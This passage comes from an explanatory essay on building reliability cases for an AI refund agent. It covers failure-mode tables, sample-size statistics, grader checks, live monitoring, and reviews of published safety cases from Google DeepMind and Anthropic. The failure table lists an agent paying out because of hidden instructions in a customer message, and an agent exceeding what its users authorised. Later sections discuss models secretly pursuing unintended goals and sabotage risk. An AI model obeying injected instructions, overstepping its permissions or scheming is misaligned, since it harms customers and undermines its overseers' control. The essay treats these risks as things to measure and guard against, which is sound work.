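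Pan and his co-authors adapt FMEA to AI by sorting failures into four levels. A component can fail, for example when a model gives a wrong answer. An agent's loop of planning, acting and checking can fail, for example when it retries without limit. The agent can exceed what its users authorised. A group of agents, or the people overseeing them, can also fail. One incident can involve all four levels.

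Part of the table for the refund agent might read:

| Failure | Likely cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund twice | The payment system times out and the agent tries again | Two payments for one return | The payment system rejects the second |
| Applies an old policy | The search finds a document that the shop has replaced | A decision cites an expired policy | The search excludes expired documents |
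| Pays because the message contains hidden instructions | The agent treats a customer's text as an order from the shop | A refund with no matching return | A separate program checks each payment against the order |
| Reveals someone else's details | The agent can open any customer's record | It opens a record unrelated to the request | It can open only the records of the customer who is logged in |

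Engineers often rank the rows by rating severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the three. This can rank a mild failure above a severe one. A privacy breach rated 10, 2 and 5 scores 100, while a wrong reason code rated 3, 8 and 5 scores 120, so the shop would fix the reason code first. It is safer to deal with the most severe failures first and use the product only to rank failures of similar severity.

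The people who fill in the table will miss some failures, but they can start from faults that others have found. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 resolved issues and code changes from 40 software projects and analysed 385 faults in detail. The faults rarely stayed within one component, which is a reason to include rows for the connections between components, such as the one between the agent and the payment system.

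### How many requests to test

To estimate how often the agent fails, the vendor needs a random sample of real requests. If the agent's true rate of serious errors is p, a sample of n requests will contain m = np of them on average. For rare errors, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), the chance of seeing exactly one is m × e^(−m), and the chance of seeing exactly two is (m² ÷ 2) × e^(−m). As in the rule of three, the upper bound is the m at which a result this good or better would happen only 5% of the time:

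No errors: e^(−m) = 0.05, so m ≈ 3.00

At most one: e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, so m ≈ 4.74

At most two: e^(−m) × (1 + m + m² ÷ 2) = 0.05, so m ≈ 6.30

Dividing by 0.001 gives the number of requests needed to support the vendor's claim:

| Serious errors found | Requests needed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| At most 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
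| At most 2 | 6,300 | 87% |

The smallest test is cheap to run, but even an agent with one-fifth of the claimed failure rate will fail it almost half the time. A vendor that expects its agent to be only slightly better than the claim should plan a larger test.

The vendor should also choose the number of test requests in advance. Suppose it plans 3,000 requests, finds one error, and then extends the test to 4,750 and finds no more. If it always extends the test in this situation, an agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass about 7.6% of the time, instead of the 5% implied by the stated confidence level.

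### Why repeated runs count for less

Three thousand runs are not always 3,000 pieces of evidence. Suppose the vendor has only 300 different requests and runs each of them ten times. How much the repeats add depends on the correlation between runs of the same request. At a correlation of 0, a repeat is as informative as a new request, and at 1 it always gives the same result as the first run. The effective number of runs is

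n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of runs per request and r is the correlation. If r is 0.5, this gives

3,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 545

With no errors, 545 independent runs support a claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 180, which is far weaker than 1 in 1,000. The vendor needs more requests, because running the same 300 a hundred times each would barely help. At this correlation, each request can never count as more than two independent runs, however often it is repeated.

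The correlation differs between kinds of task, so the vendor has to measure it. In NIST's work on the statistics of AI tests, a set of models averaged about 83% on two groups of questions, one about tables of data and the other about logic. Repeated answers to the same question were more consistent for the table questions, and scores also varied more from one table question to the next. Repeating a table question would therefore have added less information than repeating a logic question.

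Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a January 2026 draft on automated tests that covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and reporting the results. The Princeton researchers say the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

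### Tests aimed at particular failures

Random requests seldom trigger the rare situations in an FMEA. Suppose the payment system times out in 1% of requests, and the agent pays twice in 2% of those cases. The fault then affects 1 request in 5,000, which is a fifth of the serious-error rate the claim allows. A random sample of 3,000 requests would include about 30 timeouts and have a 55% chance of containing no double payments. If the vendor staged 300 timeouts instead, it would expect to see about six double payments.

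Pan and his co-authors call this accelerated testing, a term from engineering, where a manufacturer might run a part hot to make it fail sooner. For AI, they describe running the system more often, giving it difficult or hostile inputs, and introducing faults in the software around it. Testers should record whether the agent finished the task, kept to its permissions, and checked its facts.

The vendor chose the staged tests for being difficult, so before combining them with the random sample, it has to weight each result by how common the situation is in real use, as in the calculation above (1% × 2% = 1 in 5,000). If nobody knows how common a situation is, a staged test of it can reveal a fault but can't produce an overall failure rate.

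### Checks on the grader

The sums so far assume that the grader notices every serious error. If it misses a fifth of them, the vendor needs

3,000 ÷ 0.8 = 3,750

requests without a detected error. To find out how many the grader misses, the vendor can plant known errors among the test results. If the grader finds 80 of 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, which raises the number needed to about 4,200. Planting more errors would narrow this uncertainty.

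Different errors need different graders. A program can reliably find double refunds by comparing every payment with the order. A privacy breach is harder to recognise, so a person or an AI model has to read the conversation. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good results, staff would have a manageable number of false alarms to check, fewer than 40 in a test of 3,750 requests.

Developers increasingly use AI models as graders because they are fast. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, lists scale and consistency among the benefits of automated evaluation. But consistent grades can still be wrong, because a grader may overlook the same error every time.

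The choice of grader adds uncertainty that the usual confidence intervals leave out. Messing (2026) explains in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that results vary with the model that does the judging, the wording of its instructions, and its randomness setting. This variation can reverse a conclusion, and collecting more data makes the intervals more misleading, because they shrink around a figure that the grader may have shifted. The vendor could grade part of the sample with a second model and a second set of instructions, and report the worse result.

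### Monitoring in use

Tests before release can't show everything that will happen afterwards. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found broad agreement that companies should monitor AI systems in use, but few established methods for doing it. Their NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, divides monitoring into six categories, including whether the system still works as intended, is secure, and complies with the law.

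The shop can't rely on complaints to find errors. A customer who receives too little will write in, but one who receives $200 too much may not. Staff would have to check completed requests at random, including those nobody complained about.

If they check 100 requests a day, they collect as much evidence in a month as the original test of 3,000 did. If the agent's serious error rate rose to 1%, they would have a 95% chance of finding an error within three days. If it rose to 0.3%, three times the promised limit, they would need ten days for the same chance. In those ten days the agent would handle 20,000 requests and make about 60 serious errors. A program that compares all payments with orders every night would find some kinds of error much sooner.

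Pan and his co-authors also want every action to pass a checkpoint outside the agent's control. The checkpoint's response should depend on the risk, so it might log an odd request, ask a person to confirm a large payment, and cut off an agent that tries to open other customers' records. They would judge the checkpoint by the serious actions it misses, the false alarms it raises, and how quickly it stops a problem.

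### The corrective-action loop

A reliability case should describe what happens after staff find an error. Engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). They record each failure, find its cause, make a repair, and check that the repair worked before closing the record.

Suppose that in the third week, staff find that the agent has refunded a customer whose bank had already returned the money. The record includes the agent's version, the steps it took, the amount, and the number of requests handled so far. Investigators find that the agent couldn't see bank disputes and that nobody had listed this failure in the FMEA. The vendor changes the payment program to check for a dispute before it pays.

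One request in 500 involves a dispute, and the agent had been paying wrongly in a tenth of those, or 1 request in 5,000. To show from live requests that the fault had become rarer, the vendor would need about 15,000 without a repeat, which would take more than a week. About 30 staged disputes without a repeat would provide the same evidence in an afternoon. Live monitoring is still worthwhile, because the repair could cause a new fault, such as blocking refunds that customers are owed.

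The vendor should then add the failure to the FMEA and the staged tests, and search old records for other cases of it. Pan and his co-authors treat a new version of a model or policy as a repair too, and compare failure rates before and after the change.

### When the evidence expires

The case should list the events that would invalidate its evidence. A new model would require a new random sample. A change to the refund policy would require tests of the affected decisions, and a new payment system would require repeating the timeout tests. If the shop opened in Germany, the vendor would need a separate sample of German requests. The vendor should also suspend the claim if the number of serious errors exceeds the limit, even if nothing has changed.

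Vendors can save the test requests and rerun them on each new version. The requests become a less useful test if engineers use them to improve the agent, because it may learn to handle those 3,000 requests but do worse on others. Vendors therefore need to keep some requests hidden from the engineers and regularly replace them with recent ones.

### Safety cases and the published examples

The closest established documents to reliability cases are safety cases, which argue that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965 and that other industries followed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on safety cases for AI systems more advanced than today's. Its *Safety Cases* list has five entries published between December 2024 and June 2025, including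 sketches, an example and a template.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provides a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer describes how an attack could cause harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for the attack, and links the results to the overall claim. The paper calls the template a proof of concept, while AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* presents it as usable for some current systems.

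Feakins and colleagues think much of this work starts too late. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases tend to focus on the moment of release and on what testers couldn't make the model do. So the refund agent's FMEA and access limits belong in its case, because they explain why errors should be rare.

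Google DeepMind has published a safety case for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised its clear structure but found many of the gaps that also weaken advertised accuracy figures. DeepMind did not define severe harm, state how long the case was valid, or specify whether the system included tools and memory. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

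The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document to decide whether to release the model or had written it as research.

Anthropic has published reports on the risk that its deployed models act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged this risk to be very low but not fully negligible. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* calls that report the first document resembling a safety case from a model developer. METR has reviewed the reports as an outside organization. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted copy of a 2026 version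 from Anthropic and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

The reports also state which models they cover. METR (2025) notes that Anthropic applied the pilot's conclusion to future models only within a specified scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that a 2026 risk report covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

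None of these documents gives a rate for the ordinary errors that customers meet. Pan and his co-authors filled in every heading of a reliability case using the California disengagement records, but they are outside researchers analysing old test data. The safety case for SMIRK, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites, covers a research component that brakes for pedestrians. Waymo is probably the company closest to a full case for a system in public use, because it publishes its miles, its definitions and a human benchmark. No company appears to have published all the parts described here for a deployed chatbot or agent.

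### What testing can't establish

No reliability case can show by testing alone that failures are extremely rare, because the testing would take too long. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered a standard for airliners of one accident in a billion hours. Showing by flying alone that an airliner meets it would take about 3 billion accident-free hours, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying around the clock. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software, also in 1993.

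The refund agent's claim is nowhere near that limit. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 still allows two serious errors a day at this shop, and a company might want 1 in 100,000. Like the rate Pieces advertised, that would take 300,000 clean results to support, which is five months of the shop's traffic.

A separate control can reduce the number of test requests needed. If the agent proposes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, and a payment program that checks each refund against the order stops at least 99% of those errors, then fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests would result in a serious error. The vendor could support the two figures with 3,000 test requests in which the agent proposed no serious errors and 300 planted errors that the program stopped every time. Each figure would have 95% confidence, so the combined claim would have at least 90% confidence.

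Testing the checking program with planted errors works only if those errors resemble the agent's real ones. If the agent and the program both read the same wrong order record, the program will approve the agent's mistake. Such shared failures are hard to rule out by testing, so the case has to explain why the two would not fail together. A strong claim then rests partly on confidence that comes from outside the tests, as it does for driverless cars. Even so, Strigini thinks the simple arithmetic is useful for identifying claims that would be too optimistic even under ideal conditions.

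### Whether a written case becomes paperwork

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for how they affect people's thinking, and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues accept that a badly made case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision without scrutiny. They reply that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Marks has seen a similar problem in security assessments, where completing the process can become almost as important as what it was meant to reveal.

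Vendors have an incentive to write a favourable case. To counter this, Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe. Google DeepMind had assumed, for instance, that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 as a counterexample, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth.

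The review of the Google DeepMind case is good evidence that outsiders can find weak arguments in a published case. It is also evidence that the developer may not find them alone. A buyer could ask its vendor for an independent review, but few could pay for one like this, which took six people about four person-months for a single round. A buyer could at least ask for a section describing the results that would prove the claim wrong.

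### Whether evidence can keep up, and what it costs

Rao and colleagues list the pace of change among the main obstacles to monitoring AI. A vendor has to start testing again with each new model, though an automated run of 3,000 saved requests may take only hours. Evidence about controls outside the model lasts longer. A payment program that rejects double refunds will still reject them after the model changes, although a new model may make kinds of error that the program doesn't check.

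While the evidence is incomplete, the vendor can make a weaker claim. After 500 clean requests on the new version, it could say that serious errors affect fewer than 6 in 1,000 requests. The shop could require a person to approve large refunds until the figure improves.

If staff spend five minutes on each of 3,750 test requests at $40 an hour, grading costs $12,500. If a serious error costs the shop $150 on average and the agent handles 2,000 requests a day, errors would cost up to about $110,000 a year if the agent met its claim, and about $550,000 if it failed in 1 request in 200. The test is cheap if it stops the shop from using an agent that fails that often.

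A shop with 20 requests a day would lose about $5,500 a year even with the worse agent, which is less than the test costs. It would do better to have a person approve each refund, or to use the vendor's evidence and check a small sample of its own requests. The objection is much weaker for the vendor, which can spread the cost of a full case over all its customers. These loss estimates leave out harm to other people, such as a customer whose address the agent gives to a stranger, so a shop that counted only its own losses would test too little.
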